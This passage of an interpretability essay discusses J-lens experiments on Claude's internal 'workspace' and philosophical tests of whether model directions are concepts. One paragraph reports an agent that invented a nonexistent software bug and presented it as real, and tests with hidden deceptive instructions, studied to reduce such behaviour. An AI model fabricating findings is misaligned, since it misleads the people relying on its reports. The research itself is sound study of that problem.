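The small share of variance is also hard to interpret because J-lens vectors describe how later layers read an activation, not how earlier layers wrote it. In the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, the model writes "cat" as $(1, 0)$ and reads it with $(1, -0.75)$. The best multiple of the reading vector accounts for only 64% of the squared length of an activation that contains nothing but "cat". So some of what seems to lie outside the J-space may be the same content written in a slightly different direction.

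The two-step questions are better evidence. The "ant" vector is defined by the word "ant", but the experiment measures whether the model says "6", and that definition doesn't guarantee that later layers will look up the number of legs. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the intermediate before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" vector already contains some of the "6" vector.

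In another experiment, removing a J-lens vector made the model more likely to say the vector's word. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a country, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked Claude to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing the "France" vector at layers 38 to 54 made Claude about five times as likely to name the implied country by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name that country when asked to. Removing another country's vector by the same amount raised the error rate much less. At later layers, removing the vector made Claude less likely to say the word under either instruction, as one would expect from the vector's definition. So the earlier vector seems to represent what the sentence is about, which Claude needs to know to avoid naming it.

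The researchers also used training to test the link between speech and silent reasoning. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. In a second test, on role-plays with hidden deceptive instructions, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement and made the untrained model worse. The first test is good evidence that these directions influence behaviour that involves none of the words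 that define them.

### What the directions leave alone

The J-lens vectors pick out a special part of a model's processing only if they don't drive everything it writes. The researchers gave Claude eight passages in different languages and swapped the J-lens vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French, Claude said that the Spanish passage was in French. Asked for an author who wrote in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so a word can be present in the J-space without affecting what the model is doing.

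The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the experiment does not rule out that Claude continues in Spanish because it copies the language of the passage, where the J-space was intact.

The line-width experiment described earlier closes that gap, since the researchers swapped the numbers at every position and Claude's line breaks still didn't move. But with no numbers in the readout, there was little to swap. A third version of the task, in which the researchers asked for the first letter of the count, is more informative about what the J-space does. Claude answered "F" for a count in the forties. Swapping in numbers from the sixties changed the answer to "S", although Claude never wrote a number. Numbers appeared in the readout at more positions in this version than when the researchers asked for the count directly.

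The same property can also have two representations that change independently. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They measured "python" with the J-lens and real Python code with a probe from which they had removed the J-space component. Across four such properties, the instruction usually raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations and left the probe's reading almost unchanged. Text that really had the property moved the probe's reading by three to six standard deviations. For example, a real past-tense sentence strongly activated the tense probe, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. So there may be no single direction for "Python" or "past tense", if one direction represents a property the text has and another represents a property the model is thinking about.

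To see which tasks depend on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification, grammar judgements and multiple-choice questions, but it fell more on translation, summarising and trivia questions. Performance on mathematical word problems fell less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

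### One vector for many uses

The paper takes its name from a neuroscience theory that the brain has a "global workspace" whose contents are available to many processes at once. If the J-space works like this, the same vector for "France" should work in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The researchers tested this by making the same swap in four questions per category, for countries, months, animals and number words.

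The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but only 34 of 144 trials across the other three categories, and it never worked with number words. Success was more likely when the original concept's vector was strongly active before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. Either way, the experiment supports a shared format for countries much better than a universal one.

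The researchers also looked for signs of broadcasting in the model's weights. They fed single directions into the next MLP and compared the size of its output with the size it produced for random directions. For J-lens vectors in the middle layers, this ratio, which they call gain, rose to about 10. It stayed near 1 for the directions that individual neurons write.

This result also follows partly from how J-lens vectors are defined. Suppose the later layers multiply the first coordinate by 10 and leave the second alone, and a token's row of the unembedding is $(1, 1)$. Its J-lens vector is then $(10, 1)$, which is within 6 degrees of the direction the layers amplify. J-lens vectors will tend to have a high gain in any network that amplifies some directions more than others, and Ostrow and colleagues find such uneven amplification. A better comparison would use directions that have an equally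 large effect on the final activation but aren't tied to particular words.

Attention heads provide somewhat better evidence. The researchers looked for heads that amplify J-lens vectors and copy them to other positions without mixing them up. The best 1% of heads did this much more clearly than the best heads for a rotated copy of the same vectors. The researchers then injected a concept into Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. Claude normally reported the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they removed these heads. Removing the same number of random heads didn't lower the rate. On ordinary text, removing the amplifying heads changed the top prediction at only 5% of positions.

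In one measurement that didn't use the J-lens, the researchers replaced the vector for a country's name with a mixture of the vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38, where J-lens readouts begin to make sense, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other. Something in the model therefore changes at that depth. But the change isn't specific to the J-lens vectors, because the part of the activation outside the J-space switched almost as sharply.

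### What lies outside the J-space

The researchers used SAE latents to take a rough census of features inside and outside the J-space. They computed the dot product of each latent's direction with every J-lens vector, which gives one score per token, and then measured the kurtosis of the scores. (They report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve instead of 3.) A high value means that the latent lines up with a small group of J-lens vectors. These are some examples:

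| What the latent responds to | Excess kurtosis | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits and ranges | 20.9 | In the J-space |
| First digit of a page range in a citation | 0.5 | Outside |
| Loop variable in a loop that counts down | 0.3 | Outside |
| Section headings in academic papers | 0.3 | Outside |

The latent for numerical limits is in the top 0.1%. Its highest-scoring tokens are the word "limit" in several spellings and languages, and it is active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model isn't about to write "limit". For the other three latents, the highest-scoring tokens are unrelated to what the latent responds to.

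High kurtosis alone isn't enough to place a latent in the J-space, because latents that only make the model produce a particular next token have it too. The researchers call these "motor" latents and count them separately. Without them, the share of latents in the J-space peaks at about 15%. The J-space latents activate more strongly than average but, in the later workspace layers, less often. Most of the other latents seem to handle syntax and bookkeeping, like many of the position and formatting features described earlier.

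This doesn't show that 85% of the model's features have no words. Latents can combine or divide features, so the percentage of features may differ from the percentage of latents. A latent can also have low kurtosis because its name takes several tokens, or because it relates loosely to many words. Since J-lens vectors exist only for tokens, the census can't distinguish a feature the model couldn't describe from one it would describe in a sentence.

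The comparison also suggests that J-lens vectors may not be the best description of the workspace. In some earlier workspace layers, the latents with the highest kurtosis had an even larger gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers think these latents may be closer to the directions the model uses, because the latents don't have to match single tokens.

### Where the lens fails

Because readouts are restricted to single tokens, "blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers tried to fix this with a "template lens", which averages the activations just before a given word in many passages and corrects for how activations usually vary. It finds longer words well, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses a different method to extend the J-lens to phrases. In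 five open models, swapping one concept for another with this method promoted the answer that matched the new concept in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 7% to 28% for a template lens and at most 5% for random directions.

A readout is also just a list, so it can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space carries this binding, meaning which entity has which role. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the ten most active J-space directions at the entity's token produced a binding-specific loss of 0.275, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1, although the model still recalled the concepts 92% of the time. The same removal caused no such loss in Qwen3.6-27B or Gemma-3-12B, but recall of the concepts also fell in Gemma-3-12B, which makes that result hard to interpret. It is therefore unclear whether models usually keep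 such relations in the J-space.

Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who can't say whether the cause is noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content they fail to recognise. In the first third of the model, nearly all readouts make no sense. There may be nothing there for the model to put into words, or the averaged Jacobian may be too crude over so many layers.

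### Outside comments and tests

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the brain theory that inspired the project. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with Jack Lindsey, one of its authors. Their commentary is therefore less independent of the paper than an ordinary review would be.

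Independent researchers can test the method on open models, and it needs so little compute that *JLence*, a reimplementation for small Qwen and Gemma models, runs on a single Mac. The most informative results come from *MicroLens* (2026), where the method clearly worked on Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model from another company. On two fact-lookup tasks, J-lens swaps produced the new entity's answer for 73% and 45% of pairs. Logit-lens swaps at the same layers did so for 2% and 16%, and random changes of the same size for at most 1%.

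On antonyms and translation, however, J-lens swaps worked at most 7% of the time. Copying over the whole activation from a prompt with the new word worked 80% to 88% of the time, so the activation contained the word in a form that the J-lens couldn't detect. An antonym swap had succeeded in Claude, changing its Chinese answer from "big" to "long". In Gemma, only one antonym pair in 100 behaved like that. The difference could come from the models' size or the choice of examples.

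*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares J-spaces between models and reports that those of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. If so, the vectors are arranged similarly across models but don't have the same directions. There is no reason to expect the directions to match if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the workspace account. It studied how models use an answer suggested by an outside source, such as a calculator that reports 137 when the correct result is 127. Models often identified a suggestion as wrong when asked to check it but then adopted it anyway, in 93% to 100% of cases on one kind of logic problem. In Llama, the J-space contained none of the state that determined whether the model adopted the suggestion.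 Adoption depended on a different part of the activation from the model's stated assessment of the suggestion, and the same separation appeared in Qwen.

Weighing evidence looks like the flexible reasoning that should run through a workspace. A defender could reply that these models adopt suggestions automatically, and the J-lens paper does propose that processing in a language model could be defined as "automatic" if it doesn't depend on the J-space. But under that definition, no experiment could find automatic processing in the J-space or flexible processing outside it. The workspace claim can be tested only if someone sorts tasks into automatic and flexible in advance, and the J-lens paper's results show how hard that is. Removing the J-space hurt performance on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice ones, and naming the capital of France, which takes a single step of recall, followed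 the J-lens swap. According to the paper, it is not yet possible to predict which tasks will need the J-space.

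## When a direction counts as one of the model's concepts

A J-lens vector makes a model more likely to say a word, but that alone doesn't make it one of the model's concepts. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a concept is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, the parts that make up thoughts. On that view, a direction must represent something to be a concept, and even that may not be enough.

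### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into tests for language models. She splits a model in two at some layer. The earlier part turns an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the later part turns $h(s)$ into an output. Over all the inputs $D$ of a task, the activations form a pattern,

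$$h(D) = \{h(s) \mid s \in D\}.$$

This pattern represents a property $Z$, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, if it meets these criteria:

1. **Information.** The pattern carries information about $Z$.
2. **Use.** The model uses that information to do the task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about $Z$.

Probes easily find information in a model's activations, but carrying information is not enough to make a direction one of the model's concepts. Smoke carries information about fire, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, but has no concept of fire. It is harder to show that the model uses the information, because that requires an intervention, and the interpretability illusions showed that even a successful intervention can mislead.

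Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. She imagines that BERT, an older language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT processed "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a noun as a verb.

If information alone determines what a direction represents, the direction cannot misrepresent anything. In the pentagon network, activating features 1 and 3 together produced a reading for feature 2, which was absent. If direction 2 represents whatever makes it active, it represents "feature 2, or features 1 and 3 together", and the reading is correct. We can call the reading an error only by appealing to something else, such as the network's task of rebuilding its input.

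Some philosophers leave misrepresentation off the list. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a test that any theory of content should pass, and holds that information and use determine what a state represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits it, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The disagreement has limited practical importance, because anyone who accepts that a model can be wrong about a property needs an account of content that allows for such errors.

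Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory, and they apply to parts of a system, not to what the whole system thinks. By Chalmers's standards, even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature. So a direction could meet all three criteria without being one of the model's concepts.

### Recombination and report

Many philosophers add that concepts must combine freely. Gareth Evans proposed this in 1982 as the generality constraint. Under this constraint, someone who can think that Paris is old and that Rome is large must be able to think that Paris is large and that Rome is old. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) reports considerable debate over what the constraint should require, and *The Generality of Particular Thought* rejects a strong version of it in favour of a weaker one.

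To recombine concepts freely, as the constraint requires, a model needs some way to record which concept has which role. Adding their vectors isn't enough, because a sum has no order. The vectors for "dog", "chased" and "man" have the same sum whether the dog chased the man or the man chased the dog.

Chalmers describes work by Feng and co-authors that found one such way. When a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, the vectors for each name and its country have the same values in a "binding subspace". Suppose for simplicity that this subspace is a single coordinate, where "Greg" and "Italy" both have the value 0.3 and "Anna" and "France" both have 0.8. If we swapped the values for "Italy" and "France", the model would treat Greg as living in France. The rest of each vector would stay the same, as we should expect from recombination.

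A failure is also easy to recognise. For example, researchers have edited a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then recommends flying to Rome to see the tower, but when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the edit didn't reach a robust representation of the fact.

The remaining condition is that the model can report what it is representing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts as elements of deliberate conscious thought, which it says excludes some categories of speech sounds. English speakers, for example, hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/ without needing a representation of /r/ that they can reason with. Being able to say what one is representing is good evidence that the representation is available for deliberate thought. In a language model, though,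 raising a word's score is too weak to count as a report, because the "motor" latents in Claude do that and seem to do nothing except produce the next token.

### Features, concepts and attitudes

Even a complete list of a model's active concepts would leave out most of what people want to know about its thinking. Chalmers separates four things that such lists tend to run together:

| | What it is | Example |
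|---|---|---|
| Feature | Anything an interpretable latent corresponds to | Sycophancy |
| Concept | A representation of a thing or category | Golden Gate Bridge |
| Proposition | A content that can be true or false | The Golden Gate Bridge is large |
| Attitude | A stance toward a proposition | Believing it, wanting it, supposing it |

A latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters its user. That makes sycophancy a feature of the model, but a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, just as a person can. The latent may track the model's behavior without representing that concept.

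Knowing which concepts are active also isn't enough to tell which proposition the model is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough to tell the model's attitude to it either. A model that represents an earthquake in a city may believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or be working out what would follow if one did. The same concepts could be active in all three cases, even though they would lead to very different behaviour.

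A list of active features also misses beliefs that are not in use at the time. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Chalmers expects a network to store such standing beliefs in its weights, where a record of its activations would not show them.

He therefore proposes the more ambitious goal of "thought logging", which means recording a system's attitudes over time. One entry in his example is a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a particular chess move will win. SAEs might supply a log of concepts if researchers could tell which latents are concepts. Researchers would still need to know how the concepts combine and which attitude the model takes toward the result.

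Probes allow some progress. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, decoded from its activations whether a square held a black or white tile, and then changed the activation to match the other colour. The network's moves changed to suit the altered board. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence than probing alone that the network has something like a belief about the square. But correct labels for training a probe are much harder to find outside a game.

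A representation may have to meet further conditions to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires coherence (roughly, that a model's estimates for related claims fit together) and uniformity (that the same representation works across subjects), as well as accuracy and use. Coherence doesn't apply to a representation of grammatical number, because "plural" isn't a claim that could contradict another.

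### Five cases

The researchers who studied the following examples weren't testing for concepts, so these verdicts are inferences from experiments with other aims.

| Case | Information | Use | Error | Recombination | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neuron | Some | Yes | Unclear | No sign of it | No |
| Character-count curve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within one task | Not in this form |
| Weekday circle | Yes | Yes | Yes | With numbers | The days, not the circle |
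| "Einstein" latent | Probably | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| J-lens vector for "France" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Across several questions | By definition |

The entropy neuron, which makes predictions less confident, becomes more active when a passage repeats, so it carries some information about the text. The model clearly uses it. But if it makes a prediction too cautious, it is hard to say what it has misrepresented. It also has the same kind of effect whatever else is active, because it shrinks all the logits together. It seems closer to part of an attitude than to a concept, since it affects only how confident the model is in a prediction.

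The character-count curve meets all of Harding's criteria. When researchers replaced one count with another, Claude broke lines as though the false count were true, as a model with a mistaken count should. The count also combines with the line width and the length of the next word, but only to decide where the line ends. The conclusion about whether Claude can report the count is less certain, because it comes from the J-lens experiment on a different Claude model.

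It is hard to decide whether the model's concept is the whole weekday circle or each day on it. Moving a point around the circle changes the answer to "Two days from Monday is", and the model combines the day with different numbers. Each day also has a name that the model can say. But according to a post about Mallory's work on representation in language models, a medium can vary in ways that don't affect the operations that use it. If later layers respond only to the nearest day, the model has seven concepts, and the circle is only the medium in which it stores them.

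The "Einstein" latent sounds the most like a concept but has the least evidence of being one. Researchers broke its direction into parts such as "scientist" and "German", but they didn't change the latent to see what GPT-2 would do. The same parts recur in other latents, which is a kind of recombination, but so far it has been shown only in the dictionary and not in GPT-2 itself.

The vector for "France" has the best evidence of recombination, because swapping it usually changed Claude's answers to several different questions about a country. Whether it can also record roles, such as which country invaded which, is less clear. Its success on report adds no further evidence, because researchers compute the vector from its effect on the word. Better evidence that it represents the country, and doesn't merely promote the word, comes from a task in which Claude had to name a country that a sentence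 did *not* describe. When the sentence implied France, removing the vector at middle layers made Claude more likely to answer "France", which suggests that the vector had carried information about which country to avoid.

Which cases qualify therefore depends on the standard. The character count, the weekdays and "France" all meet Harding's criteria. Requiring that the model can also report the concept rules out the character count, and requiring recombination across many tasks leaves only "France" with much support.

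Even there, saying that the direction carries the concept is safer than saying that it is the concept. Harding distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the physical pattern, from its content. The same content can have several vehicles, as Claude's two representations of "Python" suggest.

### Concepts without words

Requiring a model to be able to report a concept risks confusing the concept with a word for it. Donald Davidson defended a requirement of this kind for all thinkers. He argued that having a belief requires understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding comes only from interpreting other people's speech. On his view, a creature without language has no beliefs, and no thoughts either, because other attitudes depend on belief. Harding's criterion is much weaker, since it requires only that a representation can be wrong, whether or not anyone understands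 that it can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several problems with the argument. It is unclear why a creature needs the concept of belief before it can have beliefs, and non-verbal experiments suggest that animals and infants have at least some grasp of what others think. Davidson adds that if a dog's master is Mr Smith, we can't tell whether the dog knows that its master is home or that Mr Smith is home. Speech leaves the same kind of doubt, because words need interpretation too. When a model outputs "France", the word might mean the state or the territory, so a readable word doesn't fully settle what a direction represents.

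Birds that hide food are a good example of what can count as evidence instead. Some recover food from more than 10,000 hiding places in a season. Birds of one species keep track of where they hid food, how quickly it will spoil and whether another bird was watching. They collect perishable food first, unless it is likely to have spoiled already, in which case they go for longer-lasting food. Those that have stolen food themselves will re-hide their own after another bird has watched them hide it. Without words for any of this, the birds combine information about place, food and onlookers in different ways to suit the situation.

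Robert Brandom compares animal representations to thermometers, which respond reliably to something but don't reason about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that it isn't clear what kind of reasoning he requires and that animals do much more than detect things. A similar dispute over whether bees have concepts is about recombination, and the fact that bees can't talk doesn't settle it. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, argues that the well-motivated versions of Evans's generality constraint support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that honeybees don't satisfy the constraint.

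The evidence from infants is harder to classify. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, argues that some innate representations are conceptual and not merely sensory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, infants track objects during their first year in ways that depend on assumptions about objects, but these early representations may not be concepts. Between the ages of three and four, children seem to acquire a concept of belief that they can put into words. If having a concept required being able to report it, younger children could not have a concept of belief, however well they anticipated what other people would do.

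So a model's ability to report a representation is better treated as evidence that the representation is widely available than as a requirement for calling it a concept. Researchers could test the character count more like birds, by changing it and seeing whether the model chooses a shorter synonym near the end of a line or gives a different answer about how full the line is. If the same curve affected all of these, there would be good reason to call it a concept, even if no number appeared in the J-lens.

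The comparison with animals has a limit because a language model does everything by producing words, so any effect on its output could easily be mistaken for a report. When the "ant" swap makes Claude answer "6", Claude is using a representation of ants to count legs, not reporting that it was thinking about ants.

### One inventory still to be found

Realists about features think that a model has one correct list of units, which better methods would find. Their argument has these premises:

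1. A model produces its output by computing with internal variables.
2. The model's weights and activations determine which variables these are, whatever researchers choose to look for.
3. Dictionaries disagree because the methods have flaws, such as too few latents or a penalty that favours combinations.

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind criticises a strong version of this view, which holds that the whole computation operates on directions and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both claims are true, a large enough catalogue of directions completely describes the model.

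The two claims are independent. A model could compute entirely with directions and still use some that people can't interpret from examples. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, a variable that records how many times a procedure has run. It has an exact role but matches nothing in the input or output, so a list of texts on which it is active would reveal very little.

Smith's main objection draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess player might look up an explicit rule about how knights move, but if applying a rule always required another explicit rule, the process would never end. At some point the player must just be disposed to move knights correctly. Smith applies this to the chess program AlphaZero. If it chooses one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, some variable may record the choice, but there may be no variable that represents the reason.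 In that case, even a perfect catalogue of directions would omit much of the system's knowledge.

In a later review of the post, Smith writes that he should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thinks a similar regress always ruled out versions in which every feature has a meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands it.

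A realist can reply that an inventory of explicit representations was never meant to include every disposition. The regress also doesn't arise if a direction gets its meaning from what the rest of the network does with it, which is close to Smith's own view. These replies leave the realist with a more modest position, in which the inventory is correct but doesn't explain everything.

The claim that the feature basis is unique is harder to defend. In the two-neuron network, two different pairs of variables matched the result of every swap. The realist can treat both pairs as descriptions of the same plane, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. But then the correct list of features would include subspaces with no preferred directions inside them.

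Such an inventory would also leave open what the variables are about. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance, XYZ, fills the rivers and looks just like water. Two models with identical weights, one trained here and one there, would have the same direction for "water", but many philosophers would say it refers to a different substance in each model. Chalmers thinks researchers can usually avoid the problem by describing content more narrowly, for example as "the clear liquid around here".

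### Units that depend on the question

Pluralists draw a different lesson from the failure to find one dictionary. They reason as follows:

1. An explanation of a model answers some particular question about it.
2. Different questions call for different units.
3. Apart from how well they answer such questions, nothing makes one set of units the right one.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Circuits for verb agreement are small when described in terms of neurons, while the character count is easier to understand as a curve. Chalmers, who calls himself an explanatory pluralist, accepts this much. He thinks an account of a model's algorithms will often predict its behaviour better, while an account of its goals and beliefs can reveal reasons and general patterns that are hard to see in the algorithm. One can agree with him and still reject the third premise, because each kind of question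 might have one right set of units.

Smith supports the third premise with an example. He studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found SAE latents that seemed to indicate whether a noun was singular or plural. Judging by the texts that activated them most, though, many of these latents appeared to have a narrower meaning. He argues that neither reading is the real meaning, because a latent's meaning is how the network uses it, which can vary.

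Harding's criteria allow for such variation, since they define representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this definition makes claims about representation much less general. If a direction represents "plural" only relative to one task, that representation can't explain how the model handles a new task.

A pluralist can answer that a task may be as broad as one likes. Harding defines a task as any set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are, so predicting ordinary text could count as a single task. The general claim that a direction represents "plural" is then true if the direction does so across that whole task, and false otherwise.

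Pluralism must also exclude bad explanations, since a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm for its task. It could require that the chosen units predict the results of interventions not used to choose them. That rule is sensible, but it makes the third premise less convincing. Whether a new prediction succeeds depends on the model, so the model at least partly determines which units are right.

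### A privileged few

One can also give up on a full inventory and still think that some representations deserve to be called concepts. On this view, a concept is something a thinker can put to many uses. Models compute with many things that serve one narrow purpose, such as entropy neurons, and only the minority of representations that are available for many uses count as the model's concepts. The J-lens work is the most developed attempt to identify them.

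The claim that availability divides a model's representations into two groups is the weak point, because availability comes in degrees and the results depend on the test. J-lens swaps usually worked with countries but never with number words, and it would be strange to conclude from this that Claude has concepts of countries but not of numbers.

Defenders can reply that a blurred boundary still allows clear cases on either side. They could also measure how many different tasks a representation affects instead of classifying it. This would avoid tying concepts to single words, and a feature like the character count could score higher as researchers found more tasks it affects.

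Some philosophers would say this measures the wrong thing. Quilty-Dunn argues against requiring concepts to be stimulus-independent (roughly, usable when nothing in front of the thinker prompts them), a condition he associates with Camp's *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), among others. He thinks concepts are a certain sort of representation, and that having them requires no particular abilities. In his view, the representations with which we perceive objects are already conceptual and have the structure of propositions before a creature can use them in inference. If that is right, researchers should look for a format that binds concepts into propositions, as in the example of Greg and Italy, and worry less about how many tasks a direction affects.

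Whether a direction counts as a concept is partly a question about the word "concept" and partly an empirical one. We could settle the use of the word by calling widely used representations "concepts₁" and reportable ones "concepts₂", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the same approach would turn a dispute about what is morally good into one about terminology. The empirical question for language models is whether directions that recombine freely also tend to be reportable and widely used. If so, we can predict a good deal about a direction from calling it a concept. If directions usually have some of these properties without the others, it would be more informative to say which ones a direction has. The five cases show that this can happen, but they weren't chosen at random, so they are a poor guide to how often it does.
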